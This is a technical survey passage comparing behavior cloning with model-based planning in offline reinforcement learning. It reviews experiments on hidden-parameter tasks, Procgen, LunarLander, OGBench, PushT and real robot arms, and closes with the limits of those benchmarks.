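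Knowing the exact reward function isn't enough either, even for a learner that can practise and ask questions. With two steps per episode, the learner may still need on the order of $|S|/\epsilon$ rounds, because the reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead there. Adversarial imitation with a small reward class needs few demonstrations, but it has to learn the transitions from practice.

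The paper's experiments test what happens when the learner's network is too small to copy the expert. In four simple control tasks, the expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Each offline method had 10 expert trajectories, and each interactive method had 10 rounds of expert queries. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks, but both got worse as the network shrank. OVI performed well even with 2 units per layer. An offline method that also learns value functions generally deteriorated faster than OVI, which fits the proof that a small value class helps only a learner that can query the expert.

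## Experiments on families of simulated tasks

Nair and Doshi-Velez offer their theorems partly to explain earlier experiments. They cite two papers, from 2018 and 2019, in which methods that learn a policy directly did better than a model-based method when every patient or machine had its own dynamics. Both papers used three simulated tasks from the 2017 paper that introduced the model-based method. Unlike the theorems, all three papers assume that the learner cannot observe what distinguishes one patient or machine from another.

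### Hidden parameters

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced a framework for this situation. A hidden-parameter Markov decision process is a family of problems like the one with patient contexts, except that the learner never sees the context, which is a short list of numbers $w$. Each member of the family, called an instance, has its own $w$, which stays fixed. An instance can be a patient or, in an example from *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017), a bat of unknown length and mass that a robot has to swing. A learner that knows how the family varies needs only a few swings to work out what kind of bat it has.

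The original method predicted the next state as a weighted sum of shared functions of the current state, with the hidden numbers as the weights. Learning these functions required every training instance to go through the same combinations of states and actions. This is possible with robots, which engineers can drive to the same position, but not with patients.

Killian and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so the spread of its predictions widens where data are scarce. The network takes the state, the action and five numbers that stand for $w$, and predicts how the state will change. All instances share the network's weights, but each has its own five numbers. In one test, the spread for an instance was three times as wide in places it had not visited, even though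 an instance of a different type had been there often.

When a new instance arrives, the method takes three steps:

1. It runs one exploratory episode.
2. It adjusts the five numbers until the network's predictions match what happened, and then fine-tunes the network's weights.
3. It trains a new policy from scratch on 500 episodes that the network imagines.

The simplest of the three tasks is 2D navigation, where an agent crosses a small square to reach a goal. A hidden parameter, either 0 or 1, determines whether "north" moves the agent up or down, where a wall stands and which way the wind blows. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two links has to swing its tip above a certain height using only a motor at the joint between the links, whose masses and lengths are hidden. The last task uses a set of equations to simulate how HIV infection responds to treatment. Every five days the learner sees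 six blood markers and prescribes one of two types of drug, both or neither, while 22 hidden parameters describe the patient's physiology.

On Acrobot and HIV, the method found an optimal policy after the one exploratory episode. On Acrobot, the other model-based learners needed an extra episode, and a model-free learner took longer still. On HIV, a model trained only on the new patient's first episode was useless. A single model for all patients did better, but not as well as one that distinguished between patients.

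These results show how quickly a learner can adapt to a new patient once it has a large batch, but not how small that batch could be. The network learned from 500 episodes per training instance. One HIV episode covers 1,000 days, so each of the five training patients supplied about 1,370 years of simulated treatment. Nair and Doshi-Velez, by contrast, assume one course of treatment per patient. Killian and colleagues also did not test behavior cloning.

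### Direct Policy Transfer

Yao, Killian, Konidaris and Doshi-Velez brought cloning to this setting in a 2018 workshop paper, *Direct Policy Transfer via Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. According to *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2019), the method starts with a separate optimal policy for each training instance and clones them all into one network, whose inputs are the state and an estimate of the hidden parameters. On a new instance, the policy starts with a placeholder estimate. A Bayesian neural network that models the transitions refines this estimate during the episode, which changes the policy's behaviour without any planning in the model.

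Nair and Doshi-Velez report that Direct Policy Transfer was more sample-efficient than the model-based approach when Yao and colleagues tested both on the three tasks. Yang and colleagues quote an average total reward of −27.7 for Direct Policy Transfer on Acrobot. They also say that their own method was at least 33% faster in 2D navigation, where it took 20 steps on average. This implies that Direct Policy Transfer took at least 30 steps.

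Yang and colleagues object that the cloned policy is trained only on states that the optimal policies visit, paired with good estimates of the hidden parameters, so it may fail in other states or with worse estimates. They also object that the method needs one optimal policy for each training instance, which is impractical when there are many. Counting only demonstrations leaves out the data needed to train these optimal policies.

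### Succeeding in a single episode

Yang and colleagues study a stricter problem in which the learner gets only one episode with a new instance and sees no rewards during it. For a hospital patient, that episode might be the whole stay. Their method, SEPT, begins the episode with a probe, a separate policy trained to make instances easy to tell apart. The probe lasts 2 steps in navigation, 5 in Acrobot and 8 in HIV. A second network then estimates the hidden parameters from the recorded steps, and a policy that takes this estimate as input controls the rest of the episode.

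They trained each method 20 times and tested every trained model on several new instances, which gave 200 test episodes in navigation and 100 in each of the other tasks. The table shows averages. An unsolved episode counts as 50 steps in navigation and 200 in Acrobot.

| Method | Steps, navigation | Steps, Acrobot | Total reward, Acrobot | Computing time per test episode, Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
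| Policy that knows the true hidden parameters | 12 | 88 | −17.1 | 0.09 s |
| SEPT | 20 | 100 | −23.1 | 0.12 s |
| One policy for all instances | 49 | 114 | −22.2 | 0.09 s |
| One policy, trained on the instances where it does worst | 49 | 91 | −17.5 | 0.10 s |
| Policy that adapts with one training step (MAML) | 49 | 99 | −20.1 | 0.10 s |
| Model-based method of Killian and colleagues | 34 | 169 | −50.6 | 2,800 s |

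In navigation, the two types of instance need opposite actions at the same position, so no single policy that sees only the agent's position can solve both. A policy cloned from demonstrations without knowing the type would have the same problem, however many demonstrations it had. There are only two types, and both occur in training, so the learner only has to identify which one it faces. SEPT and the model-based method could do this, and both did much better than the policies that couldn't.

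Acrobot's dynamics change smoothly with the hidden parameters, so a compromise policy works on most instances. Training one policy on the hardest instances worked almost as well as knowing the true parameters. The model-based method did worst. Yang and colleagues quote a reward of −27.7 for Direct Policy Transfer, which is also lower than the −22.2 of a single policy that ignores the hidden parameters, although the two papers may not have used the same range of pendulums. Since the hidden parameters matter so little in Acrobot, it is a weak test of any method for inferring them.

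On HIV, SEPT earned significantly more reward than every other method, and the model-based method could not adapt within one episode. Yang and colleagues trained the model-based method only three times on this task because it was slow. Per test episode, the model-based method took about 65,000 times as much computing time as SEPT in navigation and about 2,300 times as much on HIV.

### Why the planner lost

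These experiments do not isolate the effect that the theorem describes. The planner in the tree failed because it could not tell two models apart from its batch, whereas the planner in these experiments had hundreds of episodes from each training instance. According to Yang and colleagues, this planner was slow on Acrobot because it had to learn a policy while controlling the pendulum. They let it update its model and train its policy every 10 steps, so in navigation it had at most five rounds before the episode ended. In its original tests, it could explore for a whole episode before it needed to perform well.

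A planner could avoid most of this handicap by training one policy in advance, on imagined episodes for many values of the hidden parameters. The policy would take these parameters as an input, so on a new instance the planner would only have to estimate them. Killian and colleagues suggest learning a policy from the hidden parameters as a possible extension.

The winning methods also did more than imitate experts. Direct Policy Transfer clones optimal policies, but it uses a learned transition model to infer the hidden parameters. The experiment therefore favours a cloned policy over planning during the episode, but doesn't show that a learner can do without a model. SEPT learned without an expert, by trial and error over 10,000 training episodes in navigation, 4,000 in Acrobot and 2,500 in HIV. Yang and colleagues compared its performance on new instances, not the size of batch it needed.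 SEPT also learns to recognise instances by training a network to predict the states and actions of the short probe trajectories, which amounts to a small model of the first few steps.

A direct test would give a cloner and a cautious planner the same expert trajectories, with the contexts visible to both, and vary the number of trajectories. Neither Killian and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran such a test.

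### New levels of a game

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) came closer to the batch setting in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used Procgen, the 16 video games from the inverse-dynamics tests, in which a program generates each level. The level is the context because it determines the starting state and the transition model. Much of the level is visible on the screen, unlike the patient's physiology in the HIV simulator.

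For each game, they trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. The batch contained a million transitions from an expert agent that had already learned the game. They compared cloning with CQL, two other methods that learn from rewards and two sequence models based on transformers. Cloning did best on both the training and the new levels. It also did best when half of the batch came from an agent that scored half as much as the expert, though such data should favour learning from rewards.

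They then trained and tested the same methods on a single level. With the mixed batch, the methods that use rewards did as well as cloning or better in most games, as earlier studies had found. So cloning did better on mixed data only when the batch covered many levels. Mediratta and colleagues point out that researchers had developed the reward-based methods on single environments, and that these methods struggled to fit even the training levels. Their poor results on many levels may therefore have more to do with training difficulties than with a lack of information in the batch.

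Performance on new levels depended much more on the number of levels in the batch than on the amount of data. Increasing the batch from 1 million to 10 million transitions with 200 levels helped only slightly, while spreading 1 million transitions over up to 100,000 levels helped greatly.

The trajectory-counting argument for cloning suggests why. It relies on independent examples, and a batch with many trajectories from each of 200 levels still has only 200 independent samples of levels. A candidate policy that fails on 1% of all levels has a 13% chance of succeeding on all 200, however many episodes the batch has from each. With 10,000 levels, the chance is practically zero. A hospital that wants to treat new patients well should therefore prefer records of many patients to long records of a few.

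Mediratta and colleagues also tested WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a written description. The context changes the goal but not the dynamics. With 452 human demonstrations, cloning scored higher on new descriptions than CQL and another reward-based method, and it completed more purchases correctly. They did not test a model-based method on either benchmark.

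### Training inside a learned game

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) chose seven Procgen games in which earlier batch methods had done badly. For each game, they collected a million transitions from 200 levels, mixing play by experts, half-trained agents and agents that acted at random. They trained one network to predict the next screen image from the last four images and actions, and another to predict rewards and the end of the episode. They then trained the agent only on experience generated by these networks, starting from recorded screens.

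Practice episodes that start at random are often too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. Güzel and colleagues therefore keep a list of the starting points and lengths of past episodes. They favour those where the agent recently did better than predicted, which they take as a sign that it can still learn from them. The table shows average returns on new levels over three training runs. The plain version starts at random points and runs imagined episodes of between 5 and 22 steps.

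| Method | CoinRun | Ninja | Jumper | Maze | CaveFlyer | Heist | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.31 | 4.22 | 3.92 | 4.03 | 3.12 | 2.10 | 4.68 |
| Learned model, plain version | 5.36 | 4.33 | 4.11 | 4.62 | 3.02 | 2.19 | 4.55 |
| Learned model, selected starting points | 6.20 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 5.41 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 5.61 |

The full method beat cloning in all seven games, by 17% to 47%. The plain version beat cloning in five, but mostly by small margins, and averaged 4.03 over the seven games against 3.91 for cloning. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing what to practise, which a cloner cannot do because it has no model to practise in.

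The batch also suited the model, because random play gave it coverage that expert play lacks. Güzel and colleagues did not report results for a batch of expert play alone, where the theory predicts cloning would have the advantage. They trained the agent on the average of several reward predictions rather than on a cautious estimate. The short episodes probably helped, because errors in the predicted images had few steps to build up.

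### Caution that varies between contexts

A cautious planner penalises actions that are rare in the batch, and a batch from many contexts rarely covers those contexts evenly. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies how this affects performance in new contexts. In the test problem, a robot arm has to touch the centre of a circle with its hand, and the context is the position of its shoulder on the circle. The learner trains with four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested with any position on the circle. The correct joint movements are the same for every position because moving the shoulder only rotates the problem.

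They proved that underestimating the value of actions by any amount does no harm in such problems if the underestimate is the same in all equivalent contexts and still leaves the best action clearly ahead. They also proved that a much smaller underestimate can lead to arbitrarily bad results in new contexts if it differs between equivalent contexts. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks and optimal behaviour in the training contexts.

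In simulations with ordinary networks, performance on new shoulder positions stayed close to optimal when underestimates were uniform, even if they were 10 times the maximum return. When underestimates were uneven, performance got worse as they grew.

Weltevrede and colleagues studied value functions, not transition models, but the same problem could affect a planner with penalties. Suppose a drug works equally well in two wards, and the batch contains 10,000 uses of it in one ward and 100 in the other. The simple count-based penalty would lower the drug's value ten times as much in the second ward as in the first. A network trained on these values could wrongly learn that the drug works better in the first ward and carry this error over to a third.

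One remedy is to tell the learner which contexts are equivalent, usually by adding rotated copies of the recorded data to the batch. Weltevrede and colleagues found that training the final policy to act consistently across rotations worked better. Both methods require knowing the symmetry in advance, which is easier for a robot arm than for patients.

### Dynamics from outside the family

Most of these tests draw new contexts from the same distribution as the training contexts. Yang and colleagues went slightly further on Acrobot, varying the masses and lengths by up to 0.3 in training and 0.35 in testing. If the new dynamics can be anything, a cloner needs a way to stop, such as the method from Goel and colleagues that hands over control when its uncertainty is high.

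The number of alternative policies it checks against depends only on the tolerated error and the required confidence, not on the horizon or the size of the policy class. Checking each step separately would multiply the data requirement by up to $H^2$. In the running example, the rate $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ gives about 13,900 trajectories of each kind to keep both the rate of unnecessary stops and the loss below 10%, or about 21 million with the theorem's constants. Experts who randomise make the problem harder. Goel and colleagues prove that a learner that must return a policy from its class can then need on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ labelled demonstrations, even when each episode has only one step.

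## Comparisons on shared datasets and on robots

The theory predicts that cloning does best on expert data and that a transition model becomes more useful as the batch covers more actions. To test this directly, researchers can give both methods the same batch and vary its quality. D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated tasks that Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020, made such tests routine. For its walking and running robots, it offers batches from random, half-trained and expert policies. On these tasks, cloning was strong on expert data and nearly useless on random data, where the model-based methods of the time did comparatively well. However, Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, point out that model-based methods struggled in D4RL's large mazes, where a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal.

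In 2021 Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues published robomimic, which compared learning methods on demonstrations by people who steered robot arms remotely. Behavior cloning with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, beat the offline reinforcement learning methods on this data. Those methods learned values from rewards without estimating a transition model, so the result is evidence against using rewards but does not test planning with a learned model.

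### Expert demonstrations

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds planners to the comparison, using PushT, a simulation in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. Each planner uses one of two published models, DINO-WM or JEPA-WM, which turn each camera image into numerical features and predict how a sequence of actions will change them. The planners search for the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. On 96 short tasks, planning solved 62 with one model and 68 with the other, while a policy cloned from demonstrations solved 41.

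However, the PushT batch includes about a hundred noisy variants of each original expert trajectory, which probably helped the models.

On Metaworld, a simulated set of tasks such as opening doors and turning taps, the order reverses. The batch has 300 expert demonstrations for each of 42 tasks. A very simple method executes the average of the 30 recorded action sequences whose starting and ending hand positions best match the new task. It solved 127 of 168 new tasks, and a policy trained on the demonstrations matched it. Planners that began their search from recorded sequences solved 100 and 102.

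Most of that lead came from placing the hand correctly at the end. When Jia and colleagues counted only whether the object reached its target, the difference between averaging and planning could have been due to chance. The averaging method also needs the final hand position, and without it solved 13 tasks instead of 127.

### Good flights and crashes

Most real batches contain both successes and failures. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026), two people flew 872 episodes of LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a craft softly on a pad by firing one of three engines or none. A score above 200 counts as a perfect landing. The 750 training episodes include many crashes and have an average score of −38.

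The transition model was trained on all 750 episodes, and the cloned policy on the 285 that scored at least 200. At every step, the planner simulated 384 action sequences of 25 steps with the model, moved its sampling towards the 48 best and repeated this for four rounds. It then executed the first action of the best sequence. Both methods were tested on flights from the same 20 starting conditions.

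| Controller | Average score | Worst score | Perfect landings | Scores below −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, likeliest action | −190.2 | −681.5 | 2 | 12 |
| Clone, sampled action | +185.6 | −190.8 | 15 | 1 |
| Planner, model saved at epoch 280 | +162.8 | −37.5 | 12 | 0 |
| Planner, model saved at epoch 310 | +156.0 | −70.9 | 12 | 0 |

The two clones are the same network and differ only in how they choose actions. Human pilots control their descent by tapping the main engine, which they fired on about 42% of steps in successful flights, and the network learns this as a probability of firing. If that probability is 0.55 for many steps in a row, the clone that samples its actions fires about half the time, while the clone that takes the most likely action fires continuously and drifts into states that no pilot visited. Copying only the most common action removed a demonstrator's mistakes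 in some earlier examples, but here it ruins the policy because pilots control the craft by varying their actions.

The sampling clone's lead of 23 to 30 points over the planner could easily be chance. Scores vary by about 80 to 120 points between episodes, so an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 18 to 27 points. The planner's lack of scores below −100 could just as easily be chance. In a test of 100 episodes with the epoch-310 model, three scored below −100, and a controller with that failure rate has a 54% chance of avoiding such a score in 20 episodes.

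The methods also learned from somewhat different data. The clone used only 285 of the 750 episodes, and choosing them required knowing their scores, which ordinary cloning does not need. But Smolyanskiy and Shock gave the planner an advantage that no batch learner would have. They chose among 100 saved versions of the model by flying 20 episodes with each, or 2,000 in total, more than twice the number in the batch. They chose the clone by its prediction error on held-out data, without any flights.

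That advantage matters because planning with these models can stop working during training. Five of eight training runs with identical code collapsed, meaning the planner's scores fell sharply while the model's predictions on held-out data kept improving. One configuration collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 statistics calculated from the model and the recorded data, and none reliably predicted which runs would collapse.

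### Exploratory data without rewards

At the other end of the range, the batches contain no demonstrations of the task. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 23 batches for two simulated navigation environments. In the simpler one, a dot starts in one of two rooms and has 200 steps to reach a given point in the other, through a single door. Each recorded dot moved in roughly one direction, chosen at random at the start, rather than towards a goal.

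Cloning can still use such data after relabelling. Goal-conditioned cloning treats a later state in a recorded trajectory as the goal and learns the recorded actions as the way to reach it, so every trajectory becomes a successful demonstration of how to reach the states it visited. The planner, PLDM, learns a transition model on compressed images. Before each step, it searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the compressed image of the goal.

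The table shows success rates with 3 million transitions, or about 30,000 trajectories. HILP, another method in the study, maps states into a space where the distance between two states matches the number of steps from one to the other, then learns a policy that can move in any direction in that space. It uses neither a transition model nor behavior cloning.

| Batch | Goal-conditioned cloning | PLDM | HILP |
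|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories that often cross between rooms | 86.0% | 79.6% | 100% |
| No trajectory goes through the door | 8.4% | 34.4% | 100% |

Cloning's small lead in the first row is not much larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 4.5 points for each method. But all five methods without a transition model scored higher than PLDM on this batch. Sobal and colleagues suggest that learning dynamics makes little use of the trajectories' high quality.

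Without trajectories through the door, a cloned policy never trains on a goal in the other room, so the test goals are unlike any in its training data. The planner can still predict where each move leads, although its data doesn't cover the doorway either. Short trajectories cause a similar problem. Crossing from corner to corner takes about 90 steps, and when each recorded episode lasted 16, cloning failed because it trained only on nearby goals. PLDM could join short pieces into a longer route. It also did better than cloning on data from completely random movement, where a typical trajectory covers about 10 pixels in a 64-pixel room, compared with 28 in the better data.

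The ranking of the methods also changed with the amount of data. PLDM reached nearly 50% success with a few thousand transitions, equivalent to a few dozen trajectories, and outperformed the model-free methods when data were scarce.

The second environment was a set of mazes with movable walls. On a single layout, every method reached 100% success. When Sobal and colleagues trained on as few as five layouts and tested on new ones, PLDM still succeeded and the other methods failed. This would be expected if the rules of movement stay the same across mazes but the correct route changes. However, PLDM took about 100 times as long as the other methods to compute its actions.

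### Harder tasks

In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) tested PLDM and two similar planners on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots cross mazes, stack cubes and solve button puzzles. All three planners scored zero on 12 of the 13 image-only datasets. Their own method, VPFlow, also plans in a learned model but did far better. The table gives average success rates, along with the best result among four methods that learn values without a transition model.

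| Datasets | Goal-conditioned cloning | Best method without a model | VPFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a point robot (4) | 16.0% | 60.0% | 87.8% |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot (4) | 19.8% | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Moving cubes (4) | 2.0% | 27.8% | 42.2% |
| Scene with several objects (1) | 5.0% | 51.0% | 78.0% |
| Button puzzles (4) | 0.5% | 36.8% | 51.0% |
| All 17 with exact positions | 9.3% | 32.9% | 63.2% |
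| All 13 with images | 6.0% | 27.5% | 37.6% |

The recorded robots were mostly not pursuing the test goals, so cloning their behavior reproduces their wandering. VPFlow scores 54 points higher than cloning on the 17 datasets, but only part of this gap is due to the transition model, since the best method that learns values without one scores 24 points higher than cloning.

VPFlow also contains a cloned policy. A generative network learns to turn random noise into short action sequences that resemble the recorded ones, while the training also favours sequences with a high predicted value. The planner then searches over the noise, so every plan it evaluates resembles recorded behaviour. Across all 30 datasets, the policy succeeded in 28.0% of cases alone and 52.1% with search. When Hu and Xu searched over the actions directly, as ordinary planners do, success fell to 10.0%. They attribute this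 to the search finding actions outside the data whose value the model overestimates, a problem that pessimistic planners address with penalties.

The model itself is unusual because it does not learn to predict the next state accurately. It learns to predict how far each future state is from the goal. If a recorded trajectory reached a goal $d$ steps later, the value of the current state is

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma},$$

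which for $\gamma=0.99$ is −9.6 at a distance of 10 steps and −63 at 100. Because this target comes straight from the recording, the network can learn it by ordinary regression. Hu and Xu compared this with training the same network to predict the next compressed state. The prediction error fell by between one and eight orders of magnitude, but planning got worse. On the scene task, success dropped from 78.4% to 28.0%, and on one image-based cube task from 79.2% to zero.

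In the cube task, the network had learned to encode every image almost identically, which made the codes easy to predict but useless for planning. The comparison model lacked the safeguards against this that methods such as PLDM include, so the test put state prediction at an unnecessary disadvantage.

Park and colleagues also found that they needed a cloned policy in experiments with larger datasets of up to 100 million transitions. Their method, MAC, uses a model that takes ten actions at once and predicts the state ten steps later. Looking 100 steps ahead then takes ten predictions instead of 100. If each prediction had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would fall from 63% to 10%. In practice, predicting further ahead at once is harder, and MAC performed worse with very long action sequences.

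MAC draws 32 candidate actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest learned value. It succeeded 30% and 99% of the time on two very long manipulation tasks, while the earlier model-based methods scored about zero on both. When Park and colleagues replaced the flexible cloned policy with a simpler one that cannot represent several distinct ways of acting, success on four shorter tasks fell from between 50% and 100% to at most 2%. In a giant maze with a humanoid robot, MAC never succeeded, while a model-free method succeeded 82% of the time. Park and colleagues attribute MAC's failure to the abrupt forces when feet hit the ground, which are hard to predict. Their tables do not include a plain cloned policy.

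### Search errors and scoring errors

A planner that uses a learned image model can fail because it never tries a good plan, or because the model rates a bad plan above a good one. Jia and colleagues call these search failures and scoring failures. To tell the two apart, they take a task the planner failed and have the model score a sequence of actions known to solve it. If this known solution scores better than everything the planner tried, more searching might have found it. Otherwise, the model scored a wrong plan at least as well as the known solution.

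In development tests on PushT, planning with DINO-WM failed 20 of 64 tasks, and in 17 of them the model scored the known solution better than all 900 recorded and executed plans. On Metaworld, the model never scored the known solution better in DINO-WM's 67 failures. The scoring method compares the final image with the goal and was sound on Metaworld. It ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time when given the real final image, but only 54% of the time, about chance, when given the model's predicted image.

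Searching over more plans can increase the effect of scoring errors. If all the plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top-scoring of $n$ plans is overrated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is $4.3\sigma$ for the 9,000 plans in a typical search. Jiang and Xie's example of an option that wins by luck shows the same effect with fewer options. A search four times as large raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96, but on Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 of 112.

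The difference between the two benchmarks could have come from the tasks, so Jia and colleagues kept PushT the same and degraded only the model, by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The table compares two methods on 96 new tasks: planning that starts from recorded action sequences, and the averaging method, which ignores the model.

| Precision of DINO-WM | Planning from demonstrations | Averaging demonstrations |
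|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 57 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 44 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 6 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 53 |

This experiment isolates the effect of the model's accuracy better than any comparison between tasks, because the demonstrations and goals stay the same. The planner wins only while its predictions are accurate.

The lunar-lander model's largest errors were on rare events. A crash carries a penalty of 100 points. The model predicted a loss of about 80 when it observed the crash, but only 7 to 10 when it predicted the same crash from 25 steps earlier. The planner was therefore only weakly penalized for crashes that were still some way off, and relied on the small rewards for descending slowly and upright.

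Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for a cause inside such models. They trained one small inverse dynamics model on real transitions and another on transitions predicted by the planner's model, then tested each on both kinds. In some cases, the one trained on predicted transitions easily recovered the action from those transitions but failed on real ones. The planner's model receives the action as an input and can leave a trace of it in the prediction that is unrelated to the action's real effect. Predictions for different plans can then differ because of these traces rather than because of what the actions would really do.

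Across three simulated tasks, an inverse model's accuracy at recovering actions from real transitions tracked planning success much better than prediction error did. The inverse-model measures picked the better of two models 98.8% of the time when their success rates differed by more than 5%. A batch learner needs such a check because it cannot test its models in the environment. The failure of 108 statistics on the lunar lander is a reason to try this check on many more tasks before relying on it.

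### Robots

Much of the interest in cloning comes from robotics, where a person can steer the arm and record the task. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) used data from a real arm to compare cloning with planning on the T-shaped block. For the planner, an operator spent about four hours pushing objects around with no particular goal. Such data is easy to record because nobody has to reset the scene or do the task well. The planner learned to predict camera images from these recordings. It also cloned the operator's random pushing to get plausible actions to search among. The cloned policies it was compared with learned from fewer than 100 careful demonstrations of the task.

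The table gives success rates over 100 starting positions, broken down by how close the block had to come to its target. One planner scored its plans by the measured distance to the target, and the other by a measure of progress learned from videos of the demonstrations.

| Method | Within 2.5 cm | Within 5 cm | Within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, learned measure of progress | 69% | 92% | 97% |
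| Planner, measured distance | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Cloning with a diffusion model | 49% | 70% | 88% |
| Cloning with a transformer (ACT) | 32% | 54% | 60% |

The planner with the best results had more data than the clones, since it used both the four hours of play and the demonstration videos. Khorrambakht and colleagues also ran the 100 tests inside the learned model rather than on the robot, to give every method the same starting positions. The planner was therefore searching in an exact copy of its test environment, so errors in the model did not count against it. They showed examples of the planner running on the physical arm but gave no success rates. Finding a plan took just under five minutes on average.

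*World4RL* (2025) ran its trials on a real robot arm. For each of six tasks, the batch contained 50 expert demonstrations, 50 attempts by an already trained policy and 50 random trajectories. The method first trained a policy and a model that predicts images, then improved the policy by practising inside the model, without further use of the robot. In 20 trials per task, the improved policies succeeded more often than both the original ones and a separate cloned policy based on diffusion. They also acted more decisively than the cloned policies, which often hesitated partway through a task.

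This is good evidence that a learned model can improve a real robot's policy, but the policy acted without planning during the trials. The random trajectories also suit a model much better than a clone, which would be copying bad examples. With only twenty trials, a policy that truly succeeds 70% of the time will typically score anywhere between 50% and 90%. Neither experiment compares a planner with a clone on a physical robot using equal data.

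Jia and colleagues used a simulated kitchen to test models trained on recordings from real robots. The planners solved 75 and 80 of 90 short tasks, but an arm that stood still solved 69. A plan of only zero commands, which they report separately from standing still, failed 23 tasks. On those 23, planning from demonstrations solved 12, and replaying the most similar recorded action sequence solved 21.

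### Limits of the benchmarks

The results of a comparison can depend greatly on who runs it. PLDM was the most versatile method in the study that introduced it, but it scored zero on nearly every image dataset in a study that introduced a competing method. Both results may be correct, since moving a dot through a door is far easier than controlling a robot from images. But researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on the others, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from that effort and how much from the difficulty of the task. Hu and Xu took the scores for behavior cloning and the other model-free methods from the OGBench paper, and left out hierarchical methods, which choose intermediate goals. Kumar and colleagues' results also depended heavily on tuning.

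Cloning is also easy to implement badly. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated robot tasks with computer-generated demonstrations that, like human ones, are narrow, smooth and dependent on earlier movements. Policies that chose a new action at every step almost completely failed on two tasks, even with an unlimited stream of new demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. A benchmark that includes only policies that choose a new action at every step could make cloning appear to fail on a task it can do.

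Choosing which version of a policy to test causes similar problems. In Park and Levine's experiments, policies kept improving long after their error on held-out demonstrations had started to rise, so a researcher who stopped at the lowest error would have picked a much worse policy. The alternative is to pick the version with the best test scores, but a real batch learner cannot do this, and it overstates how well the chosen version performs. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained another policy inside their lunar-lander model and chose the best of 20 versions by average score over 100 flights. That version averaged +217 on those flights and +190 on 100 new ones.

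The largest gap is that most of these studies report only one batch size, which can mislead readers about which method needs less data. In the two rooms, cloning was slightly ahead with 3 million transitions and PLDM was ahead with a few thousand. More data also does not always improve performance. Park and Levine found that cloning from 50,000 episodes did slightly worse than cloning from 10,000 from the same source, even with networks four times as large. This is possibly because a policy trained on fewer examples follows the nearest recorded movement more closely and so strays less, but they have not confirmed it.
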